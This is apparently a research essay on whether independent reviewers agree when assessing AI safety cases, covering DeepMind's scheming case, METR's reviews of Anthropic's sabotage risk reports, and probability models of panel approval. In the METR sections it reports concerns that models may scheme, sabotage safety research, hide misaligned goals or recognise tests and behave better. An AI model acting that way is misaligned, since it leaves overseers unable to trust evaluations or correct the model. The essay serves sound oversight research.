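In their appendix on the logic of the argument, Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. It had acknowledged, for example, that its human comparison data were sparse and noisy, and that companies might have economic reasons to oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers judged the case incomplete because it left defeaters unresolved, and DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

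DeepMind and the reviewers therefore shared half of the listed doubts but drew different conclusions from them, as the ethics committees did about opt-out consent in the WHEAT trial. More testing might resolve some of the doubts, but it would not settle how much doubt a company may accept when other people bear part of the risk.

The other two counter-cases are partly about this. In one, the objection is that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight, which it did not describe in enough detail to assess and which may weaken when reviewers are tired or trust AI too much. In the other, the objection is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it, such as how it controls changes and whether anyone can veto a release. The counter-cases show that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none is meant to show that the model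 would cause it.

Google has since changed its rules. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. A model that reaches this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but Google requires a safety case only for its higher, "critical" levels. Google may accept the risk if its precautions have reduced it to "an acceptable level", or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Google gives no number for "acceptable" and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

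### Did the six reviewers agree with one another?

The six initial readings could have shown how consistently people review a safety case, since each reviewer wrote down doubts before the team discussed them. But Barrett and colleagues describe the results only for the team as a whole and don't say how many reviewers raised each doubt, so readers can't count the overlap. If they published the six lists, someone could score them much as Trace and Kolstoe scored the minutes of ethics committees.

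According to the appendix on the initial readings, the reviewers already found it clear that the case was incomplete. Most of the later findings had appeared as initial doubts, "at least when aggregated" across the team, and people with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance found more of them. This suggests that the reviewers agreed more on the verdict than on the reasons, as ethics boards do. But they had all studied the same method the week before, which may partly explain why they agreed on the verdict.

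The team also dropped some potentially important doubts for lack of time. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when the ability might be partial. Another was that DeepMind presented its case as an argument about the model's inability but relied partly on human control. A second team with the same four person-months might have pursued these doubts and dropped others.

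### What do engineers in other industries do?

Engineers with long experience of safety cases face similar problems. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, mostly in North America, who had worked on real cases in industries such as carmaking, defence and nuclear power. The practitioners averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, and 16 of the 19 had reviewed cases.

All 19 relied on some form of review, and 12 used defeaters. One said that when their organisation first used defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had previously missed, and around half were hard to fix. But there is no agreed rule for when to stop looking, so one team may stop before finding a problem that another would catch. Only five described checking step by step whether each part of an argument supports the next.

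Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence in a safety case as a number, and only two had used one on a real system. Some said that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because people who don't know the method may trust it. These methods can also take a huge amount of work. One needs at least three numbers for every element of the argument, so an industrial case with about 500 elements would need at least 1,500. Diemert and colleagues also cite other researchers who tried to reproduce published examples of such methods and mostly failed or got implausible results.

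Avoiding numbers does not make assessors agree, though. Nine of the 19 mentioned subjectivity as a barrier, including that different practitioners reach different results whether or not they use numbers. Diemert and colleagues counted how many people raised the concern but did not measure how often assessors disagree. They also recruited through their own professional networks, so the 19 may not be typical.

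*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports on an earlier set of nine interviews. Participants were concerned that manufacturers, who are free to choose their own arguments in a safety case, may leave out a danger through wishful thinking or a conflict of interest. They also said that writing a convincing case takes considerable experience, which is hard to gain when companies rarely share real examples.

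### A safety case that was accepted and wrong

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and an outside adviser, QinetiQ, had supported its approval.

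Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that mattered most. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

All three organisations accepted a case that was wrong, and a second review by people with the same assumption would probably have approved it too. DeepMind's premise about human oversight is also an argument from past success, though the outside reviewers challenged it. This supports Barrett and colleagues' advice that reviewers should list possible dangers themselves before they read the developer's list.

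### Do AI safety cases meet engineering standards?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term from safety engineering but follows too little of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about cases that a developer makes just before release, using tests of the finished model. Safety engineers start a safety case early in a system's development and update it until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument.

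They add that some AI safety cases attach evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion by AI researchers that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments may matter more as systems become more capable, because it is harder to be sure of a system that nobody fully understands.

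The criticism is fair for DeepMind's case, which contains little about how the company trained the model or would manage it after release. It is less fair to the field as a whole. Buhl and colleagues had already noted that developers in some industries begin a safety case before they build the system and keep updating it, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss such steps briefly.

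The critics also seem to want somewhat different things. Barrett and colleagues ask developers for numerical risk targets and a numerical estimate of the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for advanced AI, and accept qualitative arguments. A developer could therefore satisfy one group of safety engineers but not the other. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a different objection, raised by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

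Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who don't adopt the methods of established industries can't cite those industries' experience as a reason to use safety cases. This is a good argument, but that experience is fairly weak evidence. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are. Better engineering practice would probably remove some of the ambiguities that led DeepMind and its reviewers to disagree, such as the missing definition of severe harm. But the reviewers of the Nimrod safety case missed the danger even though their industry had established rules for safety cases.

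## Have reviewers of AI risk claims agreed with one another?

Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's claims that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, while disputing many of its arguments. That resembles the pattern at ethics boards, but nobody designed the AI reviews to measure agreement between reviewers. They mostly show how often a reviewer agreed with the developer, which is closer to an approval rate than a measure of reliability. Better measurements exist for a smaller task, in which several experts rate the same AI responses.

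### Three psychiatrists rate the same responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

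They still agreed poorly. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for five of the factors and for all eight combined.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (how clearly the AI states its limits) | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
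| All eight factors | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The combined ICC for one psychiatrist is about the same as the ICC for one grant reviewer in Norway. If adding psychiatrists improved reliability at the usual rate, it would take nine to raise the combined ICC above 0.75, 14 to do the same for severity of harm, and 32 for boundaries.

Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a high mark required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

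Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. They may be right about the values, but the scale also didn't specify whether an explicit reminder was necessary. A rule on that point would probably have brought the scores much closer together, even if one of the psychiatrists disagreed with it.

The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist rated responses from a different clinical outlook. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail to do so. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model usually isn't given. These outlooks plausibly explain the ratings, but only one psychiatrist represented each, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits.

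Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scores inconsistently. In their methods, they say 5 is the best score on every factor. In their results, they treat a high harm score as meaning more harm, and infer that Rater C, who averaged above 4.7 on both harm factors, saw the responses as the most dangerous. If 5 meant "best", Rater C saw them as the safest. The ICCs are the same either way, but their claim that Rater C was consistently strict depends on which description is right.

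Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The figure for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was also 0.60, very slightly above suicide before rounding, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). Disagreement didn't rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition, measuring 0.51 for mild cases, 0.50 for moderate ones and 0.55 for severe ones.

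### Would weapons and cyber experts agree more?

There are good reasons to expect more agreement among chemists and security testers than among the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had to judge a single reply without knowing who would read it or what that person would do next. A chemist can check many of the steps in a model's instructions against known chemistry, and a security tester can run a model's attack code to see whether it works.

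Many tests of dangerous capabilities also don't need expert graders. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that computer-marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Computer marking prevents disagreement between graders, but experts can still disagree about what a high score means for someone trying to build a weapon. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had most of their doubts about that kind of inference.

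Assessments of the most serious threats depend more on judgment. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It relied mainly on experts' assessments of the model's strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance. Outside reviewers who read the public evidence thought the conclusion was probably right, but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

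Even if all three experts had seen no serious danger, so small a panel couldn't rule out that many other experts would disagree. If 63% of the world's qualified experts would see a serious danger, three chosen at random would still all see none about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. With nine experts, the chance is the same if 28% would see one. A company's experts are also unlikely to be a random sample, and if they discuss the model before giving their opinions, their agreement is even weaker evidence.

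Reviewers can also agree about a model's abilities and disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed the wording in 2026 to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give such people significant help, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer using the old wording could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

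### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two of the reviews were about sabotage, where a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. METR broke each argument into claims and rated every claim on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how good the reasoning was, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

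This lets readers compare verdicts with reasons. The table counts the ratings in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
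| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Verdict on Anthropic's main conclusion | Agree | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, although it found significant problems in the reasoning for more than half of the claims about Opus 4.6. The difference between the columns doesn't show that Anthropic's arguments got worse, because the first column describes a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's comments, while the second describes a report as originally submitted. The number of significant issues in the first report fell from six to three during that revision.

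METR was uncertain about only one claim, but it was an important one. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR worried that the model might recognise when someone was testing it and behave better than usual. It also thought a small survey of Anthropic's employees was poor evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR added in its summary of the review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

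Some of METR's ratings depended on information that other reviewers didn't have. Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR objected that Anthropic had said too little about whether its training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded this objection from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results. A careful reviewer with only the public report might have kept the higher rating, and would then have disagreed with METR without either making a mistake.

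More information didn't always reassure METR. Anthropic privately told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

The two verdicts differed most clearly in METR's review of a different threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from AI automating research and development as "very low". METR wrote that it would probably disagree if it had to rely only on the evidence in that report. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before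 automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

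METR agreed with Anthropic that the model was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had shown it was. If one panel judged only whthe model was safe and another judged only whether the developer had shown it, they would seem to contradict each other even if they held the same views. This may partly explain why the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case sound so much harsher than METR, since they set out to test whether DeepMind had proved its claim.

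### Two outsiders on the same step

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same overall rating in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his long commentary on the company's new report, but he rejected two of Anthropic's eight main claims and thought the arguments for several others were weak.

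Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", which is one of the two claims Mowshowitz rejected. Anthropic had listed eight ways a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe and argued that the overall risk was low because each of the eight was unlikely. Mowshowitz thought the list was useful but that it couldn't support that conclusion. Anthropic had drawn up the list itself and prepared for everything on it, so the list was little evidence of how the company would cope with a danger it hadn't thought of.

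METR had judged almost the same step a few months earlier, in the report on Opus 4.6, which also had eight pathways. It rated the reasoning as sufficient and agreed. The two outside reviewers therefore differed about the logic of an argument, and private evidence about the model doesn't seem to explain the difference. But the comparison is imperfect, because the August report covered newer models and followed several incidents that METR could not have known about.

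METR and Mowshowitz also both thought that models' ability to recognise tests could undermine Anthropic's assessment of the models' goals. Mowshowitz doubted, too, that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. He pointed out that a model had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic didn't realise this until it looked back through its records. That is also a problem for METR's reasoning, because a few weeks without a reported incident are only reassuring if someone would have noticed one.

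The Next Web reports that Anthropic's decision to raise the rating to "low" "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic had one of its own models review the report, and that review is the source for this claim. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two labels are adjacent, so the dispute may have been fairly narrow, but people who presumably had much better access to the evidence than any outsider still disagreed.

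Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. So there was no official outside verdict to compare with the internal ones.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Under its published rules, it chooses its own methods, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings. It also keeps some test questions secret, so that it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones outsiders have seen. These rules should make its assessments more independent, but they don't require a second team to repeat an assessment.

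### Seven experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks more like a test of whether reviewers agree. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts the same evidence on nine AI companies. The experts graded the companies from A+ to F in areas such as risk assessment and governance. The index grades companies' practices, not individual safety cases, but the experts had to make similar judgments about how much to trust a company's tests and promises.

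Readers can't tell how much the experts agreed, because the institute publishes only average grades and keeps individual grades confidential. For example, Google DeepMind received a C for current harms. All the experts might have given it a C, or half might have given it an A and half an F.

Experts had room to disagree on the current harms grade because each decided how much weight to give benchmark scores, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. An expert who cares most about military contracts could give a very different grade from one who cares most about benchmarks. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent.

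Some of the scores are too close for the ranking to mean much unless we know how much the experts' grades varied. Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, on a scale where a D is worth 1.0 and a C is worth 2.0. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute doesn't state how many graded each one. If five did, one expert raising a company's grade from a D to a D+ in one of the six areas would raise its overall score by 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The gap between Anthropic, at 2.66, and Mistral, at 0.33, is much harder to attribute to small differences in grading.

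The same problem makes changes over time hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions. Its practices or the evidence about them may have got worse, but the panel also gained a new member, and readers can't tell how much that affected the grade. The institute could fix this by publishing each reviewer's grades under a code letter instead of a name. Anyone could then calculate an ICC for each area.

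It is also hard to tell from the published comments how far the reviewers agreed. The institute quotes reviewers who called companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", but it doesn't say how many reviewers thought so. Reviewers could also share the same errors, because the institute can't verify most of what companies report and assumes that official reports are truthful.

### How close is this to duplicate review?

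None of these is a duplicate review, in which two groups judge the same argument independently. METR's sabotage reviews come closest, because Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the same reports. But Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review both times, so if the two groups agreed, the draft may have influenced METR.

Anthropic's later plan for its report on a model called Mythos Preview had more potential to show whether reviewers agree. Anthropic planned to give the full text to the Stress-Testing Team and some external reviewers, and to ask all of them whether it had removed the right passages from the public version. If it also asked them to rate the same list of claims before they saw each other's answers, it would have a small duplicate review with little extra work.

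The comparison with ethics boards is therefore suggestive at best. In both fields, reviewers have tended to agree on a verdict more often than on the reasons for it. METR and Mowshowitz both accepted Anthropic's overall rating but disagreed about whether its list of threats was adequate, much as two ethics committees might approve a trial while objecting to different parts of it. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also objected that no outsider had checked the evidence on chemical and biological weapons.

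But most of these were fairly easy cases, like the routine studies that ethics boards nearly always approve. The reviewers thought the models were well short of causing a catastrophe, so their reviews reveal little about how they would judge a model close to a threshold, when a refusal would cost the developer a lot of money. The argument inside Anthropic over "low" and "very low" suggests that reviewers may start to disagree as the risk rises.

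Reviewers who agree can also all miss a problem that the developer's report leaves out. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that the filters meant to block such help had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access, and they had exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it raised its February rating to "low".

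According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote the February report. Ten panels could have read that report and all accepted the rating, because nothing in it would have led them to the gap. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

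## How many unsafe systems would an inconsistent panel approve?

Nobody knows, because nobody has measured how often panels approve unsafe AI systems. But a simple model with assumed error rates can show what the answer depends on. In the example below, about 3% of the systems that one panel approves are unsafe. With three independent panels, the figure ranges from 0.2% to 6%, depending on how many must approve.

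### One panel

Suppose every system is either safe or unsafe, and a panel reads the developer's safety case and approves or rejects it. All three inputs are assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of submitted systems that are unsafe | 10% |
| Chance that a panel approves an unsafe system | 25% |
| Chance that a panel approves a safe system | 90% |

Of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe, and the panel approves 25 of those. It also approves 810 of the 900 safe ones, so 25 of the 835 systems it approves, or 3.0%, are unsafe.

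That share depends heavily on how many of the submitted systems are unsafe. If half were unsafe, 22% of the same panel's approvals would be unsafe. If only 1% were, 0.3% of its approvals would be. A panel could therefore have a good record mainly because most of the systems it reviews are safe.

Two such panels, judging independently, would agree on 80% of cases, and their kappa would be 0.28. Angell and colleagues found a kappa of 0.286 for British ethics committees, so the assumed panels are about as consistent as some real ones. But this doesn't confirm the assumed error rates, because panels that approved 62% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones would also have a kappa of 0.28. In that case, 6.5% of the systems they approved would be unsafe.

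The length of safety cases is one reason to doubt that the error rate is very low. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who is 95% confident in each component should be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. A system can still be safe when the argument for it fails, so the error rate can't be calculated from these figures. Developers may also be able to support one claim with several separate arguments, which would raise confidence in it.

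### Three panels

Now suppose three panels judge each system independently, with the same error rates. If the developer needs only one approval, an unsafe system fails only when all three panels reject it. The chance of that is 0.75³ = 42%, so the system passes 58% of the time. If all three must approve, it passes 0.25³ = 1.6% of the time.

| Rule | Unsafe systems approved (of 100) | Safe systems approved (of 900) | Unsafe share of approvals |
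|---|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 25 | 810 | 3.0% |
| Any one of three | 58 | 899 | 6.0% |
| At least two of three | 16 | 875 | 1.8% |
| All three | 1.6 | 656 | 0.2% |

The "any one of three" row shows what happens when developers can shop for an approving panel. With ten panels to try, an unsafe system would pass 94% of the time. The odds are the same for a developer who sincerely thinks the first panel made a mistake and asks another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

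Much of the harm comes from hiding earlier refusals. Suppose two panels reject a system and a third approves it. Of 1,000 systems, about 14 unsafe ones and 8 safe ones would get that sequence of verdicts, so the chance that the system is unsafe is 63%. Someone who hears only about the approval, and assumes it was the only review, would put the chance at 3%. A rule that developers must disclose earlier refusals would therefore be very valuable, even if they may try again.

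If a system needed three approvals, only 0.9³ = 73% of safe systems would pass. Developers would have to withhold or rework 244 of 900 safe systems, compared with 90 under a single panel. Fewer would be blocked if the panels tended to object to the same safe systems.

Whether the stricter rule is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that a company accepts more bad projects if either of two reviewers can approve them, and rejects more good ones if both must approve. The stricter rule is better when the projects that split the reviewers are, on balance, not worth accepting. In the safety model, two panels would split on about 200 of the 1,000 systems, and about 38 of those would be unsafe. Approving all 200 makes sense only if approving an unsafe system does less than 4.3 times as much harm as blocking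 a safe one.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each of *n* panels approves with probability *p*, and at least *k* must approve, then

P(approved) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* panels from *n*. The best *k* rises with the share of bad projects and with the harm they do. For the three panels here, "at least two" is the best rule when approving an unsafe system does between about 0.6 and 16 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Above that, requiring all three is best. For a system whose failure could kill thousands of people, a ratio well above 16 seems easy to defend.

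Combining several panels can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose we split four panels into two pairs and approve a system if both panels in at least one pair approve it. Unsafe systems then pass 12% of the time and safe ones 96%, which is better than a single panel on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers like this, even very fallible reviewers can sort projects perfectly if they do better than chance, and that only the cost of reviewing prevents it. But combining panels this way works only if the reviewers' errors are independent.

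### A shared blind spot

Suppose that something, such as a false statement in the developer's report, misleads every panel into approving the same 10% of unsafe systems. Each panel independently approves each of the other 90% with probability 0.167. These figures are also assumptions, chosen so that each panel still approves 25% of unsafe systems overall (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.167 = 0.25). One panel's error rate would therefore not reveal the shared errors.

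When all three panels must approve, an unsafe system now passes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.167³ = 10.4% of the time, up from 1.6%. Requiring approval from five panels lowers this only to 10%, and only 59% of safe systems then pass. Requiring three approvals rather than two is also harder to justify, because it is now better only if approving an unsafe system does more than 35 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

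The blind spot slightly reduces the benefit of shopping, from 58% to 48%, because a second panel is less likely to contradict the first. It also raises the panels' kappa from 0.28 to 0.32, so they look more consistent, even though no panel is more accurate and their combined verdict is much less trustworthy.

There is good evidence that people who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment studied programmers, but reviewers who all read the same safety case are in a similar position.

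Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, apply the same reasoning to safety cases. Engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, and sometimes the only difference between the two is that separate teams of experts analysed the same evidence without communicating. In a worked example, one argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and even if its assumptions are true, its evidence leaves 10% doubt. Confidence in the claim is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. What a second argument adds depends on how often both rest on false assumptions:

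| Chance that both arguments rest on false assumptions | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

They doubt that anyone should expect independence. If one assumption proves false, the engineers have probably misunderstood the system more generally, which makes the other assumption more doubtful too. They also cite research showing that physicists around the world were overconfident about measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, despite checking one another's work.

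So varying what the panels examine probably matters more than adding panels. Three panels that rely on the developer's report are likely to miss whatever it leaves out. If one runs its own tests and another inspects the company's records, the three are less likely to all accept a false statement in the report.

### Averaging reviewers' scores

When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, a panel can average them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of *k* reviewers will be if one reviewer's reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, is *r*:

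reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer. Erosheva and colleagues found the same figure for NIH grant applications. At that level, a panel of three would have a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61 and a panel of six 2.04 / 2.70 = 0.76. A panel would need 18 reviewers to reach 0.9.

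Even 0.34 may be slightly too high. Studies of more manuscripts tended to report lower reliability, and giving large studies more weight lowers the estimate to 0.23. Six reviewers together would then reach a reliability of only 0.64. No comparable figure exists for reviewers of AI safety cases.

The formula can work well for averaged ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Reliability rose from 0.57 for one rating to 0.94 for the average of 13, and the formula, using only two ratings per pair, closely predicted this whole increase. But Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, which many panels use to make decisions.

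The formula also requires interchangeable reviewers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five AI judges from different companies and therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

Averaging does not remove a bias that the reviewers share, and the intraclass correlation can hide it. Suppose some developers write so persuasively that every reviewer underrates the risk of their systems. The writing will then cause differences in scores that have nothing to do with safety, but the correlation counts them as real differences between submissions.

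In an invented example, real differences in safety account for 24% of the variation in one reviewer's scores, errors that all reviewers share account for 10%, and individual opinions account for 66%. One reviewer's reliability is then 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, and the average score of six reviewers has a reliability of 0.76, as before. But only 53% of the variation in that average reflects real differences in safety. Adding more reviewers would bring reliability close to 1, but would raise that share to at most 71%.

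Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of sources with correlated errors gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low. In the simplest case, where all reviewers are equally good and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred reviewers is about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

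### Is the comparison with ethics boards fair?

The evidence from ethics boards is a good reason to expect AI panels to disagree, but it can't supply the error rates in the model.

Both kinds of panel apply standards that leave a lot to judgment. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass because reviewing them is subjective. They also expect experts to disagree more about future systems than about current ones, because there are no established methods yet for showing that a model with dangerous abilities is safe. In some industries, standards set how much work is enough for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves.

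Both also depend on documents that the applicant wrote. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, one misleading document could fool several panels, as in the model.

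Ethics boards get very little feedback on their mistakes. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, writes that no system records how often research harms participants, and that even with such a record, it would be hard to trace a harm to a board's decision. About 2,300 boards operate in the United States, but according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), one of the agencies that oversee them aims for just three or four routine inspections a year. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* quotes the same report as concluding that the regulators had not assessed how effective the boards are. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave an explicit, measurable definition.

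AI panels would have a similar problem. If a panel approves a dangerous system and nothing goes wrong for a year, it won't learn that it made a mistake. Nobody may ever find out that a system it blocked was safe. So the model's error rates will probably remain guesses unless someone tests panels on cases with known flaws.

Unreliable review is a more serious problem for AI than for research ethics, most obviously because of the scale of harm. A bad approval by an ethics board mostly endangers the participants in one study, while a bad approval of a widely used AI model could endanger far more people. If 3% of approvals are unsafe, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of ten approved systems is unsafe. Regulators may tolerate a 3% rate when each mistake does little harm, but not when a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

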